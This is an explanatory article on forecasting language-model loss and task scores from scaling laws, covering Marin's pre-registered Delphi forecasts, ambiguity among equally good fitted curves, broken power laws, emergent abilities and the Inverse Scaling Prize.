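The published graph covers one group, the third easiest, which has 23 problems. GPT-4's result is very close to the forecast. According to the report, the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

The exclusions make statistical sense, since nobody can estimate a pass rate of one in a million from a few thousand attempts. But they remove the problems on which a forecast would have been most informative. If small models never solve a problem and GPT-4 does, it has gained an ability that the small runs gave no sign of. OpenAI conjectured that the formula holds for all 164 problems, but its test could not show this. (Forecasts of other task scores have a much worse record.)

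### Delphi and its recipe

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024. Its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026). Will Held and the Marin community described the Delphi forecast in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026).

Delphi is a family of language models of increasing size, all trained with one recipe. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026), which reanalysed the runs, lists 88. The 81 smallest used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations each and supplied the data for the fit. Three more used 10²¹ operations, three used 10²², and the largest used 10²³, which is 333 times as many as the largest run in the fit. That last model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, about 25 per parameter. Marin pre-registered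 a forecast of its final loss, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

The recipe uses fixed rules to choose settings, so the settings change with the size of the run. This avoids the mistakes that made the 2020 exponent wrong, such as a fixed warmup that was far too long for small models. In Delphi, warmup takes the first 10% of training. The learning rate then stays level until the last 20%, when it falls to zero, so every model finishes its decay.

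Longer runs also need a lower learning rate. Marin multiplies the rate by

(T₀/T)^0.3

where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest run this factor is 0.19. Other rules adjust the rate for the size of the model.

Delphi's optimizer, AdamH, doesn't need weight decay, the usual practice of continually shrinking a model's parameters during training. AdamH instead holds the overall size of each main block of parameters at its starting value. Developers therefore don't have to choose a strength for weight decay that might suit small models but harm large ones.

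All Delphi models share the same architectural design and train on the same data mixture, which is mostly English web text with some code and mathematics.

This matters because, as in the 2020 study, poor tuning of the small models would distort the fitted slope. The Delphi team checked the tuning separately with 3,737 training runs that varied seven optimizer settings at 24 combinations of model width, batch size and training length.

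Outsiders can examine far more of this work than of GPT-4's:

| | GPT-4 | Delphi, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Target's compute, relative to the largest fitted run | At least 10,000 times | 333 times |
| Public could see the forecast | After the result | Before the result |
| Loss measured on | OpenAI's private code | Paloma, a public collection of texts |
| Size of the miss | Not given | Within 0.2% |
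| Smaller runs | Points on a graph | Downloadable models and training logs |
| Training data | Not disclosed | Public sources, with code to rebuild the mixture |

Delphi's extrapolation was shorter, but still long enough to be risky. In the developer's example, the power law with a floor and the straight line in log compute differ by 0.29 nats at 333 times the compute. Delphi's forecast missed by around 0.005 nats.

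Calculating the exact compute-equivalent error would require the floor and exponent of the Delphi fit, but we can estimate it roughly from related figures. The Marin team used a floor of 1.5 nats on Paloma for a later model. If Delphi's largest model had a loss of about 2.5, its reducible loss was about 1 nat, and a miss of 0.2% was 0.005 nats. That corresponds to about 3% of the compute with an exponent of 0.15, or 5% with an exponent of 0.10, either of which would be excellent.

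### How hard the Delphi runs were to predict

The forecast looks more impressive when compared with the alternatives. Li and Liu applied several other methods to the results of the 81 small runs and compared their forecasts for the seven larger ones. The last column converts each error into compute, using the same rough values as above (a reducible loss of 1 nat and an exponent of 0.15).

| Method | Mean error over seven runs, in nats | Approximate factor of compute |
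|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, correcting a Chinchilla fit | 0.009 | 1.06 |
| The Delphi team's forecast | 0.018 | 1.1 |
| XGBoost | 0.128 | 2.2 |
| Chinchilla formula | 0.149 | 2.5 |
| NCPL | 0.204 | 3.5 |

The Chinchilla formula is the L(N, D) of Hoffmann and colleagues. XGBoost is a standard program for making predictions from tables of data. NCPL is a language model that other researchers had trained to predict the results of training runs from written descriptions of their settings. TabPFN is a neural network trained on artificial tables. It predicts missing entries in a new table without further training. Li and Liu used TabPFN to estimate how far each run would depart from the Chinchilla fit.

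The standard formula's error was thus about eight times as large as that of the team's forecast, although both were based on the same small runs. Even with clean data and a familiar formula, an accurate forecast depended on choosing how to extrapolate, and researchers have since found many curves that fit the Delphi runs.

TabPFN had the lowest average error, but Li and Liu tested it on finished runs, whereas the Marin team had committed to a number in advance. TabPFN was also least accurate at the largest scale, where accuracy mattered most. It was off by 0.005 nats at 10²¹ operations, 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³. When Li and Liu left out one compute budget at a time among the 81 small runs, its average error was only 0.004, so a method can be very accurate on runs like those it was given and several times worse on a much larger one.

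If the 0.2% error on the largest run and the average error of 0.018 nats describe the same forecast, the team's predictions for the other six runs missed by about 0.020 nats on average, four times the largest run's error of about 0.005 nats. A wrong exponent alone would produce the opposite pattern, because its effect grows with distance from the fitted runs. Perhaps the curve was slightly too high or too low at first and had a slightly wrong slope, and the two errors nearly cancelled at 10²³ operations. The forecast would still have been good without this luck, but 0.018 nats is probably a fairer estimate of the method's accuracy than 0.005.

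### When the loss is lower than the forecast

For its next large run, Marin switched to a mixture of experts, a model that contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model had 129 billion parameters, with about 16 billion active for any one token. Its training used a trillion tokens and about 10²³ operations, as many operations as the largest Delphi model.

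Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gave the forecast loss as 2.252 nats. The final loss was lower. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that it was within 1% of the forecast, so it was at least about 2.23 nats.

A loss below the forecast is good news for someone who wants a good model, but in a test of the scaling law it is as much a miss as an equal error in the other direction. With a floor of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.15, a model whose loss is 1% below the forecast performs as if it had received 22% more compute. A planner who relied on the forecast would have bought more compute than necessary.

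One could instead read the forecast as a promise that the loss would be no higher than 2.252. On that reading, the run was a complete success, but the forecast was much less risky. Suppose, for illustration, that any loss between 2.0 and 2.5 seemed possible beforehand and that the result was 2.235. If the forecast was 2.252 ± 0.01, the result falls 0.007 below the forecast range, and Meehl's index is 0.95. The forecast "2.252 or lower" is correct, but its index is only 0.50 because it allows about half of the possible range.

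A one-sided forecast also rewards caution. A team can ensure that its model beats the forecast by adding a little to the predicted value, and readers cannot distinguish that margin from a flaw in the law. Publishing an interval and counting a result outside either end as a failure would fix this. Nothing suggests that Marin padded its forecast, and a miss of less than 1% is small by most standards. Still, it is at least as accurate to say that the law was slightly wrong as to say that the model beat it.

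The mixture-of-experts run also shows how narrowly a scaling law applies. Hall reports that the new design was 6.7 times as efficient as the Delphi recipe in theory, and 3.6 times as efficient in practice on the team's hardware. Delphi's law was accurate to a few percent of compute for its own recipe, but it would have been off by a factor of about 6.7 for this model, so the team needed a new law.

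Researchers can choose a recipe partly because it is predictable. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, explains that pre-registration is meaningful only if the team works on the forecast and picks an architecture that it trusts to scale predictably. A second mixture-of-experts model, trained on 10 trillion tokens, had also finished within 1% of its target loss, and neither run had sudden jumps in the loss. The team did not want to lose that evidence, so it would adopt an unfamiliar design only if it expected larger gains. This is prudent, and OpenAI had similar reasons for developing predictable training methods. But because these successes come from recipes selected partly for predictability, they are weaker evidence about neural networks in general.

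A small run can appear stable when it is close to failing. In tests on a small mixture-of-experts model, Dial and colleagues at first applied the size-preserving optimizer to the embeddings as well, and it seemed to work. The gradient, which the optimizer uses to update the parameters, spiked to about 6 times its median size. When they raised the embedding learning rate by 20%, the spikes grew to about 60 times the median, and at 40% they reached about 700 times. The team then stopped using that optimizer for the embeddings. A fitted loss curve would not have revealed the problem, because it describes only runs that stay stable.

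The next run was much larger. It trained a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. That is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters. Marin published a forecast based on runs about 300 times smaller. Open Athena called it "a lower bound on performance", because the team intended to keep improving the model during training.

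That wording makes the forecast one-sided. It also makes the forecast harder to test against the run. The team updated the data mixture during the run, then moved to a second phase of data, and lengthened the passages that the model reads at once from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. The run finished on 5 November 2026, almost four weeks ahead of schedule. If the final loss is above or below the forecast, the difference can be attributed to the changes made along the way. It would be a cleaner test to use the small runs to estimate the effect of each planned change and publish a revised forecast before making the change.

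"On track" also needs a definition. On 3 September Hall wrote that the run was "lining up with our predictions". Li and Liu compared the measured losses with Marin's law at 14 points in the first 14.6% of training and found an average gap of 0.058 nats. That could be a good match or a sizeable miss, and there is no way to tell which without a tolerance stated beforehand.

Li and Liu had meanwhile made their own forecast with TabPFN, using the losses measured by 25 August, when they froze the forecast after 3.8% of training. Its average error over the same 14 points was 0.022 nats, compared with 0.079 when TabPFN was not given those early losses, which was worse than the error of Marin's law. Partial results made the task much easier, so it matters that OpenAI did not use any for GPT-4. Li and Liu acknowledge that they settled their scoring rules only after the first two results had arrived.

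TabPFN did give a two-sided interval. It predicted a final loss of 2.031, with a 90% interval from 1.850 to 2.455. A width of 0.6 nats is appropriate given the uncertainty, but only a very unusual run would fall outside it. All 14 measured losses fell within TabPFN's intervals, but neighbouring points on one loss curve are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be.

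### A forecast outside language

The particle physics forecast in *Predict before you train* used the same kind of formula on very different data. High-energy particle collisions can produce narrow sprays of other particles, called jets. The network receives the particles in a simulated jet and assigns probabilities to 210 categories, most of which describe the process or particle that produced the jet. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct category.

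The physicists fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 combinations of model size and compute, keeping the best run for each. The largest fitted budget was 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then trained five larger models:

| Parameters | Compute (operations) | Forecast loss | Measured loss | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
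| 67 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The average error was 0.26%, and the errors did not grow with compute. But the measured losses are close together, so small percentage errors are easier to achieve here than they may seem. The loss fell by only 0.028 nats from the smallest of the five models to the largest, and the biggest error was 0.005 nats.

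The simplest alternative forecast is that loss would stop improving beyond the largest compute budget used in the fit. The fitted formula gives a loss of about 0.83 near that budget, for a model with 10 million parameters that saw every jet once. That forecast would therefore have been wrong by roughly 0.05 to 0.07 nats, about ten times the scaling law's worst error.

The law's own constants also convert the forecast error into compute better than borrowed ones do. The fitted exponents are 0.225 for parameters and 0.059 for data. If data alone explains the worst miss, the model with 16 million parameters did as well as the formula predicts for the same model trained on 11% fewer jets, a factor of 1.13 in compute. If size alone explains it, the model did as well as the formula predicts for one with 10 million parameters, a factor of 1.6. Because the law depends on both data and model size,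 an error expressed in compute is ambiguous until the forecaster specifies which may vary.

All five models trained on the same amount of data, about 2.8 passes through a collection of a billion jets, so the test provides little evidence about how the loss changes with data beyond that one point. It also didn't test the law's most surprising implication, that the best model size grows only as C^0.21 and, for the full collection of jets, is 100,000 parameters or fewer, far smaller than any of the five. As with GPT-3, the loss forecast succeeded, but that didn't show that the advice about model size was right.

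The physicists used the training loss for their fit, which was reasonable because no small model saw a jet twice. If they also used it to measure the larger models, which made repeated passes over the data, memorisation could have lowered the final losses. The close agreement suggests that any such effect was small, unless an opposite error cancelled it.

The formula did surprisingly well on jets compared with Delphi. When fitted to Delphi's small runs, it missed the loss of the larger ones by 0.149 nats on average, but its largest error on jets was 0.005. Some of the difference is because the loss falls more slowly on jets, which leaves less room for error.

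The jet forecasts held up even though the fitted irreducible loss was almost certainly wrong. The fitting program set it to practically zero, but different processes can produce identical jets, so no network could always tell the processes apart. Values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted the small runs nearly equally well, with the exponent for data changing to compensate.

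## Different curves that fit the same training runs

Researchers forecast a large training run by fitting a curve to smaller ones, but more than one curve often fits the small runs. Li and Liu fitted the standard formula to Delphi's small runs, and its error on the larger runs was about eight times that of the Marin team's own forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far such fits can disagree, using Delphi's small runs and three other published scaling ladders, which are series of training runs of increasing size made with one recipe.

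### Why the small runs do not settle the curve

The floor and the exponent can compensate for each other. Take the developer's law from the earlier example, with C as a multiple of the largest fitted run's compute:

L = 1.7 + C^(−0.15)

Compare it with a rival that has a higher floor and a larger exponent:

L = 1.8 + 0.904 × C^(−0.161)

| Compute, relative to the largest fitted run | Floor of 1.7 | Floor of 1.8 |
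|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 3.695 | 3.697 |
| 1/10 | 3.113 | 3.110 |
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.704 |
| 300 times | 2.125 | 2.161 |
| 10,000 times | 1.951 | 2.005 |

The two curves differ by at most 0.004 nats over the hundredfold range of the fitted runs. At 300 times the compute, the gap between their forecasts is equivalent to a 1.7-fold difference in compute, and at 10,000 times it is equivalent to a 3.7-fold difference.

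Chance can matter for a gap as small as 0.004 nats, because a random seed sets each run's initial parameters and the order of its data. If changing the seed moves the final loss by more than that, one run at each scale cannot show which curve is right. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that all four of their ladders have only one run for each combination of model size and data. The ladders therefore don't show how much the loss varies between seeds, and a second set of seeds might have produced a different law. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the Delphi models, mentions several seeds for the larger runs held out of the fit. Those repeats help to judge a forecast, but they don't make the fitted curve more certain.

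### Searching for the best constants

Mlodozeniec and Frei studied the five-constant formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Researchers choose the constants that minimize the fitting error, which averages the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. Differences below about 0.1% count by their square and larger ones only in proportion to their size, so a few bad runs do not dominate the fit.

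No equation gives the best constants directly, so a program starts from a guess and adjusts the constants until small changes no longer help. This may happen far from the best solution, so researchers usually start from many guesses and keep the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points. But the search doesn't show how much better another set of constants might have been. On Meta's Llama 3 ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei got a better fit from 32 starting points than from 3,125.

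They then looked for other constants that fit each ladder at least as well as the result from 3,125 starting points. Among these, they searched for the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest fitted compute, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The two forecasts differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 on one ladder, 146 on another, and somewhere in between on the remaining two. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this a Rashomon effect, a term that the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

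These factors reflect poor fitting as well as ambiguity. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so some of the rival curves qualified only because the standard fits were poor. A better search would exclude those curves and narrow the range. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei's search for extreme forecasts could have missed even more extreme ones.

Mlodozeniec and Frei's synthetic example removes the first of these doubts. They generated ten losses with 2% random noise and fitted a power law with a floor. Two fits had fitting errors within 0.12% of each other, and the better one was within 0.02% of the best possible. At 300 times the fitted range, the two fits still differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute. But the data were designed to be ambiguous. The true curve's exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33, so one fit can follow the first part and the other the second.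 The example shows that a large ambiguity can remain even after a nearly perfect search, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Bounding the forecasts

Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that gives a guaranteed limit on how good a fit can be. They first rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss of every fitted run. Then they consider a box of solutions, meaning a range of values for each constant. Each run's predicted loss is lowest when every constant takes its lowest value in the box, and highest when every constant takes its highest. If a run's measured loss lies outside the interval between these two predictions, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer end.

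Averaging these unavoidable misses over all the runs gives a fitting error that no curve in the box can beat. If the search has already found a curve with a lower error than that, it discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half. It stops when no remaining box could contain a noticeably better fit than the best one found so far.

A similar search bounds the forecast. It starts with the boxes that allow the highest loss at the target scale, discards those that fit the small runs too poorly, and stops at a box in which every curve fits well enough. The highest forecast in that box is an upper bound. Starting with the boxes that allow the lowest loss gives a lower bound in the same way. In the synthetic example, every curve whose fitting error is within 1% of the lowest predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 300 times the fitted range.

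Each of these bounds took less than a minute to compute. With five constants and a strict tolerance, the search requires too much computation, so the factors of 14 to 146 for the real ladders have no such guarantee.

The guarantee also requires the formula to be right. Mlodozeniec and Frei give the curve that generated their synthetic data, and at 300 times the fitted range its loss is about 0.045, far below the guaranteed interval. The true curve has no floor, but its slope flattens partway through the fitted runs, and a power law with a single exponent can approximate that flattening only by adding a floor. The interval therefore misses the true loss, even though it covers the predictions from every choice of constants that fits the runs well.

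### Why Delphi's forecast succeeded anyway

Marin forecast the loss of Delphi's largest run to within 0.2% from runs that used roughly a three-hundredth of its compute. But curves that fit those small runs equally well differ by a factor of at least 14 in compute at about the scale of the largest run.

Part of the contrast comes from the units. With the constants in the developer's example, a factor of 14 in compute at that scale corresponds to a difference of about 0.21 nats, or 10% of the loss, which is still fifty times 0.2%.

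The kind of fit matters more. The Delphi recipe assigns one model configuration to each compute budget, so a forecast only has to say how the loss of the best model falls as compute grows. If one puts the best N and D for each budget into the five-constant formula, it reduces to

L = E + K × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

which has only three constants, E, K and γ. A joint fit in N and D must also describe small models trained on too much text and large models trained on too little. If the formula is slightly wrong for those, the constants shift to accommodate them, and the forecast for well-proportioned models suffers.

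Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured this effect on Farseer, a published collection of 404 training runs. They held out the runs with the most compute and forecast their losses from the rest. For models trained on 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the joint formula was off by 3.47% on average. Separate power laws, each with a floor and fitted at a single ratio of tokens to parameters, were off by 0.77%. However, these one-variable laws cannot predict losses at other ratios, so they cannot show whether the recipe's own ratio is best.

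The factor of 14 is the gap between the two most extreme curves, and an ordinary forecast will usually fall between them. Li and Liu's joint fit missed Delphi's larger runs by a factor of roughly 2.5 in compute, which is a large error but far smaller than 14. Marin's success is good evidence for its forecasting method, but the team could not have known which curve to trust from the fitting error alone.

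### One more constant

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues adds a term for N to a term for D, which implies that making a model larger lowers the loss by the same amount however much text it is trained on. Videau and colleagues estimated the slopes of the loss directly from the Farseer runs and found instead that extra parameters lower the loss more when there is more data. The additive formula is accurate in the middle of the range but is off by several percent where N and D are most out of proportion.

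Their alternative, the Skaling law, adds one constant, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 it is the old formula. With k below 1, more data increases the benefit of a larger model, and the reverse. (Kaplan and colleagues had already coupled N and D in a similar way in 2020, but with fewer free constants.)

Videau and colleagues tested Skaling on 112 held-out runs, the eight with the most compute at each of 14 ratios of tokens to parameters. Its average error was 0.60%, compared with 2.34% for the additive formula. A more elaborate law with nine constants had an average error of 0.80%, so Skaling's improvement does not come simply from having more constants to adjust.

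The gain varies a good deal between sets of runs. On three very large runs from the team's own ladder, the error fell from 5.17% to 0.70%. On seven such runs from Farseer, it fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%. On the original Chinchilla data, Skaling was slightly better for longer training and slightly worse for larger models. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two main ladders, but between 0.77 and 0.90 on the Chinchilla data and a set of runs on code. Videau and colleagues think differences in tuning may explain part of this. No one can yet predict k, so it is an extra parameter to fit for each recipe.

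The extra constant also makes the floor, E, harder to interpret. On the Farseer runs, the fitted E fell from 0.45 nats under the additive formula to 0.03 under Skaling. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable. A lower k slows the fall in loss at large scale, much as a higher floor would, and none of the runs came close enough to the floor to separate the two effects.

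At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, well beyond the Farseer runs, a developer using the additive formula would train on about 380 tokens per parameter, while one using Skaling would train on 20 to 40. Estimates made from the slopes, without either formula, agree with Skaling. But these estimates are also extrapolations, and on the team's own ladder the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute instead of falling.

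### Curves with breaks

Skaling still assumes that the loss always falls as N and D grow. Some measures of performance do not behave so simply. They may stay flat and then improve suddenly, or get worse for a while before improving, which researchers call double descent. For such cases, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

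y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the measure of performance, x is compute, data or model size, and a is the limit that y approaches. The symbol ∏ denotes the product of one factor for each break, which is a point where the slope changes on logarithmic axes. Each break adds three constants: dᵢ is its position, cᵢ is the change in slope, and fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. Without breaks, the formula is the familiar power law with a floor and has three constants. It has six constants with one break and twelve with three.

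Caballero and colleagues compared the broken power law with four simpler formulas on a public benchmark of scaling data. It gave the best extrapolation on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while no rival was best on more than 14% of either. The language tasks included extrapolating the next-token loss of five models to larger amounts of data. On those, the plain power law with a floor was accurate to within 0.17%, and the broken law to within 0.10%. The breaks are therefore most useful for task scores, because the plain law already forecasts the loss well.

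Their experiment on adding four-digit numbers shows where the method fails. They trained small networks on different numbers of examples and averaged over more than a thousand seeds at each size to remove the effect of chance. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples, but the formula forecast later results accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720. Even in a noiseless simulation, the fit needed points up to 415, almost exactly at the break. The method cannot predict a sharp break beyond the largest fitted run, however many smaller runs are included.

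Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough breaks, their formula can fit any smooth curve. They suggest choosing the number of breaks by setting aside the few largest fitted points and seeing which number predicts them best. This helps rule out breaks that merely follow noise in the small runs, since those will usually predict badly. The method still assumes that the curve doesn't change between the set-aside points and the target.

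### Intervals that are too narrow

If many curves fit the same runs, a forecast should come with an interval. The usual way to calculate one assumes that the formula is correct and that the measured losses scatter randomly around it, following a bell curve. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested such intervals on simulated data resembling the Pythia models. Beyond the fitted range, the 95% intervals contained the held-out losses only 61% of the time.

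They propose conformal intervals instead. To build one, they fit the law to some of the runs and measure its percentage errors on others. They then give the new forecast a margin wide enough to have covered 90% of those errors. These intervals were wider, so in the simulation they contained the held-out losses 89.7% of the time, close to the 90% target.

The method has the advantage of not requiring a correct formula or errors that follow a bell curve. But conformal guarantees normally require the new case to resemble the cases used to set the margin, and a run 300 times larger than any of them may not resemble them. If the errors grow as the prediction extends further beyond the data, as they would if the fitted floor were wrong, a margin based on small runs will be too narrow. Tests on real large runs would be more convincing than a simulation.

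### When flexibility removes the risk

A formula with many constants can still produce a risky forecast. Once researchers have fitted and published a law with three breaks, it gives one number for the next run, and that number can be wrong. But the flexibility protects the formula from refutation, because if the forecast fails, researchers can add a fourth break and say the law has held.

Caballero and colleagues consider it fairly likely that curves of this kind are the "true" form of scaling for many or even all neural networks. That claim rules out almost nothing unless someone limits the number of breaks, for example by claiming that the loss of language models has no further break below 10²⁶ operations. Skaling is riskier because it has only one more constant than the formula it replaces, and a model whose loss rose when it received more parameters would contradict it whatever the value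 of k. The additive formula is riskier still because it fixes k at 1, so the Farseer runs could count against it.

Meehl's index can measure how much risk remains if we take the spread of equally good fits as the tolerance. In the developer's example, at 300 times the compute, the straight line in log compute predicts 1.84 nats and the forecast of no change predicts 2.70, so the Spielraum is 0.86 nats. A forecast of ±0.02 nats has an intolerance of 0.95. If equally good fits disagree by a factor of 14 in compute, they cover about 0.21 nats and the intolerance is 0.76. If they disagree by a factor of 146, they cover 0.47 nats and the intolerance falls to 0.45. The forecast then rules out less than half of the Spielraum, even if the developer publishes it as a single number with three decimal places. When the spread covers the whole gap between the rivals, the law's prediction for that run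 is no longer risky.

A developer can estimate this spread before the large run and reduce it by choosing the small runs well. Videau and colleagues found that fitting Skaling requires only the low-compute edges of the grid: small models trained on varying amounts of text, and models of varying size trained on little text. On Farseer, this took about a tenth of the compute of the full grid and still gave errors of 0.9% to 1.5% on larger runs. The saving depends on using the right formula. On the team's own ladder, Skaling fitted to the edges missed the three largest runs by 1.15%, while the additive formula fitted to the same runs missed them by 14.6%.

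## Task scores: where prediction from scale broke down

People use language models to answer questions and write programs, so researchers measure more than the loss. They also test models on downstream tasks, which are tests of ability such as exams or arithmetic. Forecasts of the loss have often been accurate to within 1%, but forecasts of task scores have been much less accurate. Some scores stayed flat over a long range of compute and then jumped, and others fell as the models grew.

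### Abilities that appeared abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than guessing and larger ones did well. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which means nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

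"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes results from a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² operations. LaMDA, a family of Google models, improved only at 10²³. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer scored no better than chance, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored far better.

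A flat curve can also mislead researchers about the cause of a failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3 but used about eight times as much training compute, later scored above chance.

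A model trained on better data might acquire the same ability with less compute, so Wei, Tay and colleagues do not treat these thresholds as fixed properties of the abilities.

### How exact scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number, and each digit is one token. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability p¹⁰. The loss per digit is ℓ = −ln p, so

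exact-match score = p¹⁰ = e^(−10ℓ)

| Probability that a digit is right | Loss per digit, in nats | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The loss can fall smoothly as p rises from 0.50 to 0.95, but the score rises unevenly. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors and adds only 11 points to the score. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 removes another one and a half errors and adds 49 points.

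Short tests make the jump look sharper. A model with p = 0.50 solves about one problem in a thousand, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems and appearing to lack the ability entirely.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the exact-match score but used many more problems, even the smallest model scored above chance.

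BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the claims of emergence on it relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores: exact match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model puts the highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

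Changing the metric can also produce a jump where nobody had reported one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with network size. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

### What the scoring does not explain

For many purposes the all-or-nothing score is right, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Changing the score shows that the model was improving all along, but a user who needs correct sums still sees a sudden change. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say they have not ruled out emergent abilities, only shown that some reported ones are artefacts.

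A smooth curve can still be hard to predict. Forecasting the exact-match score requires forecasting p, the accuracy on each digit or token, and raising p to the power of the answer's length magnifies any error. If the forecast for p is 0.95 and the true value is 0.93, the score on ten-digit answers is 48% instead of the predicted 60%. On a 100-token answer, raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the score from 13% to 37%.

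Wei, Tay and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. This supports the explanation, but they pointed out that the result doesn't show at what scale the score will start to rise. They also thought the explanation incomplete because abilities emerge on classification tasks too, where the model only has to choose an option, not produce a long correct answer.

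If a jump comes only from grading each choice as right or wrong, it should disappear under the Brier score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measuring accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score at many points during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams. All three began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. Scoring therefore explains many of the reported jumps, probably including most of those in arithmetic, but not all.

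### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In the cases above, researchers could at least say that a larger model would do no worse. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, with graphs showing that larger GPT-3 models did worse on it. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. The models in the contest were trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations.

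The organisers also paid people to answer a sample of each winning task, and these people's answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time. This check was necessary because anyone can produce inverse scaling by marking right answers as wrong.

The contest received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. It gave no second or grand prize, mainly because no entrant made a strong enough case that the failure they submitted would matter in the real world.

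In most of the winning tasks, a larger model is better at something that conflicts with the instructions. One task asks for a sentence that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently, and larger models tend to complete the quotation. Another asks the model to round a number to a given number of significant figures, and some larger models consistently round to that number of decimal places instead. A third adds "not" to ordinary questions. Small models score about as well as random guessing, and above roughly 10²² operations many models score worse than that because they answer as if the "not" were missing.

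Hindsight Neglect is a task in which a model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. In one example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. On average the bet loses $46.70, so taking it was a mistake, even though David happens to win. The prompt first gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. Their answers are all correct, but they also fit a simpler rule, that a bet was right if it won. Small models score near chance, while larger ones follow the simpler rule and get the final question wrong, with accuracy falling below chance at around 10²² operations.

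Many of these trends later reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 winning tasks on PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on only four. Adding one solved example to the prompt made those four curves flat or U-shaped.

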